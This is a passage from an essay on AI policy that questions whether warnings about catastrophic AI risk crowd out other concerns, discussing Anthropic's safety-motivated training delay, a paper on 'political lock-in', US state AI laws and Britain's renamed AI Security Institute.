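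The sacrifice was limited, though. Smaller research projects continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic had sold shares to the public, too late to reduce the amount the company raised. Nor did it obviously hurt the share price, which *Fortune* reported was about 45% above the offer price by December 4. An investor might even see the delay as a sign of a well-run company. Serazio's argument can account for almost any such act, because giving something up for safety makes a company's product seem more formidable.

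Anthropic might not have delayed anything without the warnings of that autumn, since Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. There is less reason to think the delay took attention away from present harms, because filters against misuse are meant to stop things like hacking, which was already common in 2026. Critics would have a stronger case if Anthropic had moved staff to this work from, say, reducing bias, but outsiders can't see how the company assigns its staff.

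### Political lock-in

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that catastrophic stories about AI are already creating "political lock-in effects". Lock-in usually means that an early choice becomes hard to reverse because people have built institutions and careers around it. Governments might set up offices, expert panels and reporting rules for AI catastrophes during a period of alarm, then keep them after the alarm has passed. This would crowd out other issues more slowly than competition for headlines does, and it would not show up in a count of a single year's laws.

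The article's examples include von der Leyen's speech, SB 1047, and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It also cites the ties between Silicon Valley figures and the Trump administration, and claims that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped put existential risk at the center of American policy.

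Most of these examples show influence rather than lock-in. SB 1047 never became law. Bengio's group was one of four, and another dealt with transparency and copyright. The American example is mistaken, because Andreessen has campaigned against the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, which shows that the policy was not locked in.

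Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found through two academic databases in September 2024. They conclude that hardly any of the papers consider who owns AI systems, what chips and data centers they need, or how governments might regulate them. The papers tend to present AI as an independent agent that develops on its own. Officials who relied on this research might write rules for runaway machines and ignore the companies that own them. That is a plausible route to lock-in, but the review did not set out to measure effects on policy and doesn't link any law to this research. The frontier AI laws that states have passed apply to companies.

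The article also argues that any attention spent on one possible future is "inevitably" lost to another future or to a present problem. This assumes that total attention is fixed, which the record of state laws doesn't support. Legislatures enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, by MultiState's count, so there was room for more laws of several kinds.

Early frontier laws may have led to others. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that lawmakers paid closer attention to frontier models in 2026 after the first such laws passed. Illinois followed California and New York, and Connecticut copied only their protection for whistleblowers. But laws on companion chatbots spread much faster. California and New York passed the first two in 2025, and most of the 14 that other states enacted in the first half of 2026 built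 on them, according to Brennen. If the first laws on a subject shape what comes later, efforts to address chatbots that harm children have so far benefited more from this than efforts to address catastrophic risk.

Britain is the clearest case of an institution narrowing its work. The government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when talk of extinction was at a peak. At first the institute studied harm to society as well as catastrophic dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias or freedom of speech. An office with a limited staff would make this kind of change if concern about catastrophe were crowding out other work. But the change also came days after the American vice president, JD Vance, had attacked AI regulation and "ideological bias" at a summit in Paris,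 and Britain had reasons to please the new administration. Without the warnings of 2023, the institute and its work on bias might never have existed.
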